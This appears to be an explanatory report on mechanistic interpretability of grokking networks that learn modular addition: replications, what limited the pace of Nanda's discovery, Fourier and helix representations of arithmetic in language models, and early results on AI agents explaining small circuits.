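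Dani Balcells and Régis Schiavi took on the modular-addition paper as a project at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, having just finished most of ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering. The notebook in *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) borrows heavily from the course and downloads a saved training run. It runs on a Mac's built-in GPU if there is one, then tries an Nvidia GPU, and otherwise uses the CPU.

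Because the notebook starts from a saved run, it checks the analysis but not whether a newly trained network would learn the same thing. It mainly adds explanations of steps that the paper passes over quickly. One step rearranges each neuron's list of 12,769 outputs into a 113 by 113 grid, with input a along one side and input b along the other. The grid reveals a periodic pattern that is easy to miss in the list. Another step is reading the embedding matrix across inputs. Balcells had expected to look at all 128 numbers for a single input such as 5, but the waves appear when one of those numbers is plotted for every input from 0 to 112.

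575-lab trained new networks and published a checkpoint for every hundredth epoch, along with a demonstration that runs in a browser. The final network for arithmetic modulo 113 used four frequencies: 21, 26, 34 and 44. To see when each circle formed, 575-lab took the plane of the embedding that contains most of a given frequency and measured its purity, the share of the variation in that plane that has the frequency. Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

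| Frequency | Share of embedding at epoch 1,000 | Share when test accuracy passed 90% | Share at the end | Epoch when purity passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

Nanda and colleagues had already shown that the key frequencies grow before test accuracy jumps. The replication also showed that clean circles can form thousands of epochs apart, with one complete less than halfway to the jump and another only after it. At the jump, the four frequencies accounted for 54% of the variation in the embedding, compared with 92% at the end. Frequency 25 had a share of 7% at epoch 12,000 but later almost disappeared. The replication's results come from one run, so the order and spacing may differ in others.

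575-lab also found a problem with a common way of plotting embeddings. Liu and colleagues had used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plotted the first two. In 575-lab's networks, these plots looked the same at the start of training, after memorization and after generalization. The four frequencies were about equally strong, so the first two directions accounted for only about 30% of the variation and mixed several circles together. When 575-lab plotted each frequency in its own plane, the circles were clear. A researcher who relied on the usual plot could have concluded that the network had no circles.

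An earlier run with the same settings, seed and training examples ended with five frequencies instead of four, and a test accuracy of 99.84% instead of 100%. 575-lab attributes the difference to the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. This fits Ootani's experiments, where changing only the number of processor threads altered which runs succeeded. Publishing the code and seed may therefore not be enough to recreate a particular network, which makes saved weights more valuable.

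575-lab also trained a second network, on arithmetic modulo 53. In the original paper, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at that modulus with a weight decay of 1 and needed a weight decay of 5. 575-lab kept it at 1 but trained on half the table instead of 30%, and its network passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637. The larger training set is the likely reason, so for this table more data could substitute for stronger weight decay.

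*Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* adds less to the analysis. It describes another fresh run with the same three phases but five new key frequencies (9, 33, 36, 38 and 55). About 85% of neurons were tuned mainly to one frequency, much as in the mainline model. Circuit formation lasted about 11,800 epochs, nearly 50% longer than in the mainline run, and cleanup ended around epoch 16,600. The mainline model had finished by epoch 14,000, so anyone who stopped this run there would have missed the end of the transition.

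In an interactive article published in August 2023, Pearce and colleagues at Google departed further from the original experiment. They ran their sweep on a simpler task, presented the results for readers with no background in the field, and asked whether larger models, including language models, might also suddenly generalize after longer training.

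## What limited the pace of the work?

A GPU can train the mainline model in minutes, but Nanda needed several weeks to work out what the network had learned. People's time and ideas therefore seem to have limited the pace of the work more than computing power did. Most of the evidence for this is participants' recollections of a project that succeeded.

### From a simpler network to a published paper

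Power and colleagues had used two-layer transformers. Tom Lieberum, later one of Nanda's co-authors, found that a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm also grokked modular addition. He also found the periodic patterns inside it.

Nanda, who had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier, continued the analysis. In *Interlude*, he describes himself as taking time off and "poking around at some independent research". On AXRP, he says it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the explanation. He says the algorithm seems obvious now but was far from obvious beforehand.

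Nanda published the results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in August 2022. He and four co-authors then turned them into a paper, which appeared at ICLR 2023 and lists what each author did.

| Person | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Tom Lieberum | Simplified the network and found the periodic patterns |
| Neel Nanda | Found the algorithm and the main evidence for it, restricted and excluded loss, and the three phases of training |
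| Jess Smith | Ran experiments with other seeds, architectures and training settings |
| Lawrence Chan | Tested how far the results held for other networks, added the Gini coefficient, and led the framing and technical writing |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures, and helped with editing |

Nanda's estimate of two and a half to three and a half weeks covers only his own work on the algorithm. The paper doesn't give the time the others spent. Its acknowledgements list 35 people for feedback and correspondence, two for programming alongside Nanda, and two more for help with editing.

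A faster computer would have saved Nanda very little time, because his main analysis needed only one trained network. In two and a half weeks, one L4 GPU running continuously could have trained the mainline model about 1,200 times at 575-lab's speed, and an ordinary CPU could have trained it about 140 times.

Computing time mattered more for the robustness checks, which could have taken about a week on a CPU. A researcher without a GPU would have noticed the wait, but could have continued the analysis during the runs.

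### Choosing the problem and making it smaller

Grokking was already a well-known puzzle when Nanda started, and it occurred in tiny networks trained on clearly defined tasks. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview on The Inside View podcast, he says that if any mystery was made for mechanistic interpretability, it was this one. He also recalls being convinced that grokking was an obvious place to apply these methods and that nobody else was trying to.

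Few people were in a position to do this work. Nanda jokes in the interview that the field had grown from about five people to between 30 and 50, and that newcomers had better hurry. The figures are offhand, but even 50 people is a small number for a field that aims to explain every kind of neural network. With so few researchers, a good problem could easily go unstudied even if it was cheap to work on.

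The choice also gave Nanda two advantages that most interpretability projects lack. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so he could check any claim about the network against all of them. The correct answers also follow a known rule, so he already understood what the network was computing and was looking for how it did so.

Lieberum's simplification to a one-layer transformer reduced the work further, because the neurons' outputs go almost directly to the logits. In a two-layer transformer, the second layer's attention can first move and combine the first layer's neuron outputs.

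It is hard to say how much time this saved. Nanda and colleagues later found variants of the same algorithm in two-layer networks, but by then they knew what to look for. Nobody has repeated the original search on the larger network without knowing the answer.

Fast training did help with this step. To simplify a network, a researcher has to remove a part, retrain the network and see whether it still groks. If each attempt took a month, trying several versions would be impractical. Nanda says on AXRP that his experiments run very fast, and he counts this among the pleasures of the field. The project therefore needed fast training, but once a run took only minutes, speeding it up further would have helped much less.

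### Finding the right way to look

Nanda started from Lieberum's periodic patterns and still needed a week and a half to get to trigonometric identities. He says on The Inside View that he had not expected a network to add with Fourier transforms.

In the same interview, he describes three ways of working. Sometimes he looks for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. Sometimes he tries to disprove one that seems to be doing suspiciously well. When he is too confused to have a hypothesis, he plots whatever looks interesting until something surprises him, and he says this has led to most of his biggest insights. He also thinks it helps to have some guesses in advance, because someone without expectations is less likely to notice a surprise.

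This kind of exploration takes a lot of a researcher's attention because it is difficult to decide what to plot next. It takes very little computing, since each new plot reuses the same trained network.

Multiplication is a cleaner example because a small change revealed the pattern. Nguyen only had to reorder the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Training a thousand more networks and analysing them in the usual order would have produced plots that were just as crowded.

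The idea for permutations came from a conversation at a party. Nanda did not know how a network could combine them, and he asked the people around him. Two of them, Sam Box and Joe Benton, suggested representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups using matrices. Box later sent him a first draft of the algorithm that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed.

Here the work lacked knowledge that other people already had. Representation theory dates from around 1900, and many mathematics students learn it. Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and still didn't make the connection by himself. One conversation saved him a search of unknown length, which suggests that who researchers talk to can matter more than their hardware.

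### Ruling out other explanations

Checking can also take a long time, as it did with the idea from the party. The idea fitted the logits of the trained networks well, but first Stander and colleagues and then Wu and colleagues challenged it. By the 2023 interview, Nanda had heard there was a fairly compelling rebuttal but had not yet read it. He said the original algorithm might be completely wrong.

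A plausible explanation can therefore last for months, even when a computer can test the network on every input. Most of the tests in this dispute were quick to run, but it was hard to think of one whose result would depend on which explanation was correct.

Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, set two puzzles that separated analysis from training almost completely, since participants didn't have to train anything. He published two trained networks and challenged others to work out how each one functioned and what rule had produced the labels in its training data. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes one as a small image classifier for handwritten digits and the other as a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories.

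Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both puzzles at the same hackathon and, when it ended, submitted an early version of their solution for the image classifier. Their write-up, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, reports that Heimersheim added more tests afterwards. He intervened on the network's internal values and used causal scrubbing, which swaps those values between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Their notebook reproduces all the results without a GPU but needs about 13 gigabytes of memory.

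The transformer took them a few weeks longer. In a follow-up post, also called *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, they explain how the network assigns its labels but don't recover Casper's original rule. They argue that the network never learned that rule, so finding it from the weights was impractical. Casper accepted the solution with some reservations.

Computing time can't explain the extra weeks, since the solvers had the trained network from the first day. But this was one team working on two puzzles, so we can't infer much from their progress about how long such problems usually take. The transformer puzzle was also harder than modular addition in one respect, because Nanda knew the rule his network had been trained on, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to find out what the network did and whether this matched the rule.

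### Explaining the result to other people

After the analysis, the team still had to write it up, and Nanda says on AXRP that submitting the paper forced them to think hard about its narrative. He found the framing around progress measures less compelling than some of the alternatives, but it suited academic reviewers better. That framing, which came from Steinhardt, connected a finding about one small network to the wider question of whether researchers can predict sudden changes.

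How well a result is explained also affects how quickly others can build on it. One of the papers Nanda relied on was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he had helped write at Anthropic. He recorded himself talking through it for three hours with almost no preparation. Several people later told him they had read the paper without understanding it and that the recording had made it clear.

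Balcells had the original code and a course section on the algorithm, but he still found that replicating the modular-addition paper "felt like a step up in difficulty" from the rest of the course. He didn't have to train anything, so for him, too, the difficult part was understanding the analysis.

Papers also leave out most of what a newcomer needs to learn. Nanda points out on The Inside View that a paper presents a polished result, while the skill is in deciding what to try next. By 2023, he had published seven hours of recordings of himself doing research and had another 16 hours not yet published. A student with a laptop could watch how he chose his experiments, which previously required sitting beside him.

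### What the dates of later discoveries can tell us

Computing power was probably not the main constraint. Anyone with an ordinary computer could train a network of this size in 2022, but several of the main advances in explaining these networks came much later.

| Advance | Published | Months after Nanda's forum post |
|---|---|---|
| The Pizza algorithm | June 2023 | 10 |
| An account of how the ReLU neurons add up to the answer | December 2024 | 28 |
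| A few frequencies for multiplication in a ReLU transformer | June 2026 | 46 |

None of these advances had to wait for better hardware. A long gap between advances can mean either that a problem was difficult or that nobody was working on it, and the dates alone don't show which. Failed attempts in the meantime would suggest that the problem was difficult.

For the neurons, both Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had stopped short of an explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that listing the neurons' effect for every input, as Zhong and colleagues did, compresses nothing, because the list is as long as the behaviour it describes. Nanda was well aware of the wider problem. On AXRP, he called MLP layers the biggest gap in researchers' understanding of transformers and said he wanted to see someone reverse engineer the neurons of a one-layer network. It took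 about two more years to explain the neurons in this task, so it was probably a difficult problem. (Gromov had written down working weights for neurons that square their input in 2023, so the question wasn't completely open during that time.)

Much of the 46-month delay for multiplication probably reflects how few people were looking. Nanda said on The Inside View in 2023 that his algorithm also covered modular multiplication and division, though he didn't explain how. The idea of using discrete logarithms had been in print since 2024, in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, and Furuta and colleagues hadn't attempted a full interpretation.

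The Pizza algorithm falls between these two cases. Zhong and colleagues found it by changing the network's attention, and earlier researchers had little reason to look for a second algorithm while the first seemed to explain their networks. Ten months is also a fairly normal time for a team to have an idea, run the experiments and write a paper.

Interest was also moving elsewhere. In the AXRP interview, recorded while the ICLR paper was still under review, Nanda said his interests had mostly moved on from grokking. He thought such toy models were too far removed from the language models he wanted to understand. If the person best placed to continue the work had already left it, slow progress afterwards is weak evidence that the remaining problems were hard.

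The dates are therefore much stronger evidence that computing power wasn't the constraint than they are of what was. The work on neurons probably needed a new idea, and the work on multiplication may just have needed someone with the time to do it.

### What Anthropic contributed

Nanda worked on grokking as an independent researcher, but he had learned the methods at Anthropic, one of the best-funded AI companies. In the paper's acknowledgements, he thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, and especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened".

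The techniques also came from there. Nanda and colleagues say their work draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and on a second Anthropic paper, about induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. From the first paper they took, for example, the practice of treating the matrices an attention head uses to read and write information as one combined object.

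Anthropic's team found induction heads in two-layer models with no MLPs, then looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. So the tools, too, were first developed on small networks. Checking them on the larger models gave people a reason to trust methods developed on small ones, but it took resources an independent researcher would not have had.

The cost of training the mainline model doesn't include Nanda's time at Anthropic or the time that Olah and others spent teaching him, but both should count toward what the discovery required. Including them makes the project look less like something anyone with a laptop could have done. It doesn't suggest that computing was a greater constraint, because Nanda mostly took knowledge with him from Anthropic.

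Nanda later joined Google DeepMind, where he had far more computing power and access to models that outsiders couldn't study. He says on The Inside View that both advantages matter much less for mechanistic interpretability than for scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He has worked both inside and outside large companies, so he is well placed to compare them. But he was also trying to attract newcomers to the field, and telling them they needed a company's hardware would have discouraged them.

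In the same interview, he says that researchers are "bottlenecked by sucking at interpretability". He was discussing how far interpretability could go with models such as GPT-4, and argued that researchers' lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than anything inherently incomprehensible in the models. He didn't mention computing, so the remark doesn't directly support the idea that skill was scarcer than computing.

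The number of experienced mentors limited the work, and in a field of 30 to 50 people there can't have been many. Mentorship did spread beyond Anthropic. Chughtai's work on groups came out of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. Nanda was supervising nine people through it in 2023 and says that good research can come from about two hours of his time a week per project. At that rate, one mentor can support several projects at once.

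### Successes, failures and the choice of small problems

Researchers rarely publish their failures, so we mostly know about the small networks that someone managed to explain. Nanda takes the related charge of cherry-picking seriously. On the AXRP podcast, he called his grokking work "incredibly toy and neat and algorithmic" and accepted that the methods might work up to some level of difficulty and then fail completely. He counted only three well-understood circuits in real language models at the time and wanted at least 20.

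The three-week figure for modular addition comes from a project that worked. If ten other people each spent three weeks on other small networks and gave up, the average time per discovery would be much higher than Nanda's account suggests. Time for analysis would then look even scarcer compared with computing power, but research on small networks would also look less worthwhile.

People with little computing power choose questions that need little of it, so it isn't surprising that hardware didn't slow them down. The evidence shows that more computing power would have done little to speed up the work of explaining a network as small as the mainline model. It can't show that computing power was unimportant for interpretability as a whole, because anyone whose question needed a larger model either had access to one or worked on something else.

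### How rare was the idea?

Nanda also mentions on AXRP that a DeepMind researcher independently found the same algorithm. He offers this as evidence that his discovery didn't require a unique flash of inspiration and that others working on the problem could reasonably have made it.

If he is right, the work was limited by how few people with suitable training spent several weeks on this particular network, since the idea itself wasn't especially rare. If most well-prepared people would eventually find the answer, training more of them and pointing them to good problems should speed up such research fairly reliably. Adding people would help only occasionally if the work depended on exceptional insight.

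One independent discovery is weak evidence for the more hopeful view. Nanda doesn't name the DeepMind researcher or say how long the work took. Both people known to have found the algorithm had worked at leading AI companies, so it is hard to infer from them how often someone without that background would have succeeded.

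## Do larger and different models use the same mechanisms?

Several language models with billions of parameters also represent numbers with waves. They use the waves for ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around at 113. Researchers disagree about whether these models add with one algorithm or a collection of narrow rules. GPT-J, one of these models, has about 26,000 times as many parameters as the mainline model. It learned arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, so there was no strong reason to expect a similar solution.

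### Waves in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After the model's initial training on a large amount of text, called pretraining, they trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly.

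They measured how each layer changed the logits of the possible answers, then applied the Fourier transform to those changes. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. (A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers.) For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favored even numbers. Waves with much longer periods favored numbers close to 108, and the short-period waves then separated 108 from its neighbors.

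To test this, the researchers removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the answer's rough size, and attention supplies much of the information about its last digit. The mistakes fit this division, since removing slow waves from the MLPs often made the model wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing fast waves from attention made it wrong by less than 6. The MLPs must contribute some fast waves too, because removing fast waves from both the MLPs and attention did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

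The same network trained on addition from random weights reached only 94.4% accuracy. It showed no prominent fast waves and often missed the answer by one. The mainline model, however, developed its waves when trained only on a table of sums. This may be because a network can get close to an ordinary sum by estimating its size, while being close doesn't help in modular addition with arbitrary symbols.

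Pretraining seems to supply the waves through the embeddings. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached 54% accuracy when it learned addition from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings contain more than waves, though, so this experiment doesn't show that the waves alone caused the improvement.

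Zhou and colleagues also found waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without any extra training. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could see only the answers, and every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of waves, because forgetting to carry when adding column by column causes the same kind of error.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. The researchers approximated each model's activations for a number a by a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

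cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

One circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle, position 7 on the period-10 circle, and position 17 on the period-100 circle. These periods reflect decimal notation, unlike the mainline model's frequencies, which were arbitrary.

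To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with either the real activations for the right number or one of several approximations of them. For each replacement, they measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

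| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect. This is more than the nine principal components recover, even though they capture at least as much of the variation in the activations, so the helix must preserve the parts that matter for the sum. The helix does worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways as well.

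In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't establish that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, because a network that uses the Pizza algorithm also ends up with the cosine and sine of the total angle.

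### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and described their arithmetic very differently. They measured how much each neuron affected the answers to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers.

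Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another kind of neuron responds whenever the first number is even. Many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they give it the highest logit, although no single pattern identifies it.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules like these. Accuracy on the questions a rule covers started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when they switched off all the neurons for that rule. Accuracy on other questions usually fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm or a memorized table. The matching was fairly loose, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the questions that activated it overlapped with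 the rule's questions by more than 60%. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they warn that this could impose human categories on the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths. They built a stand-in for the model in which units called features replace the MLPs, because features are easier to label than neurons. For 36 + 59, one path leads to a rough total near 92. The second contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. The answer is 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

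The same feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the feature for more than explicit sums, even though the feature resembles one entry in a table of memorized sums.

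Lindsey and colleagues say the method behind these results gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are among the successes. The stand-in also reproduces the real model imperfectly. The *Polymer* result is more convincing than the traced paths because the researchers changed the real model and its answer shifted as they expected.

### How far the accounts agree

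Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same patterns. A rule such as "the answer ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, so the Fourier transform splits it into a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The periods that stood out in GPT-2-XL are four of these five. A rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" depends mostly on slow waves. The last-digit path and the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore closely match the fast and slow waves that Zhou and colleagues removed.

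*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining the accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

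A neuron in one of these groups can look like a narrow rule on its own, while the group as a whole represents a position on a circle. In questions about the time of day, one neuron with period 5 combines a signal that is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with another that is strong when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. But when the researchers added up the outputs of all the neurons with period 5, the total pointed to the correct place on a circle with five positions.

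Unlike the mainline model's neurons, Llama's can multiply directly. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth curve, and multiplies the results. Feucht and colleagues suspect that Llama uses this multiplication to combine the two numbers. If so, its calculation would differ from the mainline model's even where the waves look alike.

It is unclear whether the whole process counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that an algorithm should work on every sum, while these models make mistakes. But a model could make mistakes because it carries out a sound method imprecisely, so the errors don't settle the question. Their study also covers multiplication and division, which the helix explains less well. The models may add mainly with waves and use a looser mixture of rules for the other operations.

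### Counting months without a circle

Months and weekdays allow a more direct comparison with the mainline model because they repeat. Llama 3.1 8B also represents them in circles. Based on how the mainline model works, it would be reasonable to expect Llama to answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round a circle of 12 months.

Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the model's activations from this question into an unrelated addition question, the model answered 14. Across month questions, this method produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers in this test, so the model had not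 yet reduced them modulo 12.

The reverse transfer also worked. Activations from 6 + 8 made the model answer February to a month question. The order of the steps fits as well, since the model combines the two inputs at layer 18 and the answer's position on the circle of months becomes readable only at layers 22 to 25.

Some wrong answers came from the conversion. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but the correct sum appeared in 63% of the transfers from questions it had got wrong. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the conversion happens.

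They also tried to change the answer by adjusting the circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but had to enlarge the waves to ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire describes the account as compelling but incomplete. The transfers are better evidence because they used activations the model had produced itself. These results come from one model, and others may handle months differently.

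### Different inputs and a different kind of network

Even a small network can add without the mainline model's method if its input looks different. Quirke and Barez's *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. The model split the task into a separate stream for each digit and used different methods for different digit positions.

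How a language model tokenizes numbers probably matters for the same reason. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all receive a number such as 95 as one token. Gemma 2 9B receives each digit separately, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that it must need extra steps to combine them. Some of the similarity between the first three models may therefore come from their input format.

The waves do appear in at least one very different kind of network trained on the same task. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to add modulo 23, using pictures of the letters A to W in place of the numbers 0 to 22. Given B and C, which stand for 1 and 2, it should draw D. The training set contained 90% of the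 pairs. Each pair and its reverse were either both in the training set or both in the test set, so the network couldn't answer a test question by swapping the letters of a pair it had trained on.

With one fixed picture per letter, the network grokked, using mainly the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention layer received separate waves for a and b, but the neurons after it received mostly products of the two, with the signs that the trigonometric identities require, so attention does the multiplication here. This is evidence against the claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. The test is less direct than the one on the mainline model because the output is a picture. There is no list of weights for each answer, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate the readout directions from the network's activations.

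In another experiment, the researchers used 256 handwritten versions of each letter. The network determined the answer while the image was still noisy and refined the image's appearance in the later steps. When the researchers inserted a wrong letter, the network could correct it only if enough noise remained. They could predict quite well when the network would lose this ability from how strongly the activations were concentrated on a few frequencies (R² = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). They leave open whether any of this applies beyond modular addition, so we can't conclude much from the study about how commercial image generators work.

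### Is there grokking in pretraining?

The small networks train on the same few thousand examples tens of thousands of times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never go through the long plateau that precedes grokking.

Nikankin and colleagues partly tested this on saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, examining one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons that follow arithmetic rules in the final model appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, those that lasted to the end accounted for, on average, 79% of the contribution that all rule-following neurons made to performance. Switching off the neurons relevant to a question ruined performance even at the earliest checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an older method.

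This looks different from the mainline run, where a general solution replaced a memorized one. But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the study would have missed any sudden change before then. It also didn't separate sums that appeared in the training text from sums that didn't, so it can't show whether generalization came late. A model could also grok one narrow skill while its overall loss fell smoothly.

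### What the small networks were good for

The months experiment is the strongest case against generalizing from toy models. Llama represents the months in a circle, but its addition step doesn't use the information in that form. Earlier studies had treated circular representations as a clue to the algorithm, but predicting Llama's algorithm from its circle gives the wrong answer, even though the task is cyclic.

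A defender of toy models can reply that studying them showed researchers what to look for. Goodfire says its team wouldn't have found the addition neurons without knowing that language models represent numbers with waves, and it credits that knowledge partly to work on small transformers. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock algorithm as their starting hypothesis, and Kim and colleagues chose modular addition because they could check their findings against its known solutions. The small networks may have mattered less for finding the decimal periods, since last digits are an obvious place to start when studying how a model handles numbers.

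Nanda's assessment is close to this defence. Looking back, he thinks the work is valuable mainly because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He thinks people overrate the particular algorithm and the explanation of grokking. He also stresses that real models are complicated and that even the small one had details his team didn't fully understand. By 2025, he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse engineering large models.

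His two positions are compatible, because explaining one small network doesn't show that a large one can be explained in as much detail. In the mainline model, replacing the logits with a formula slightly improved the answers. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves and kept roughly 75% of the performance with the real inputs. Better methods may close that gap, but it appeared on two-digit addition, which is one of the simplest things a language model does.

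## Can AI research agents do this analysis?

AI agents (language models that can run experiments and use the results to decide what to do next) can explain parts of some small networks. But no published study seems to have given an agent an unexplained modular-arithmetic network and asked it to find the network's algorithm. In the closest tests, agents were often right about what a component does but much less reliable at testing their own explanations.

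### Why the gain could be large

Suppose a project needs one hour of training runs and 100 hours of analysis. If agents make the analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 101 hours to 11. Even if the analysis took no time, the runs would still take an hour, so speeding up the analysis can make the project at most 101 times faster.

Now suppose the runs take 1,000 hours and the analysis still takes 100. Making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total from 1,100 hours to 1,010, which saves only 8%. Agents that do the analysis should therefore speed up work on small networks far more than work that depends on large training runs. The mainline model resembles the first project, since it trains in minutes but took Nanda weeks to understand.

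Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and Tan points out that a researcher can check many claims by intervening on the model. But he says that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. The example above assumes that agents can speed up all 100 hours, including the hours spent finding out that an explanation is wrong.

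### Explaining 84 small circuits

The most direct test is *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). It used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more natural while preserving each component's function. Explanations of a transformer can therefore be checked against its program.

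One of these networks takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Its MLP detects each "x", and an attention head computes the running fraction.

The agent receives the list of components that matter and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It then gives the component one of five labels and writes a description. It also describes what the whole network does.

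| Model behind the agent | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

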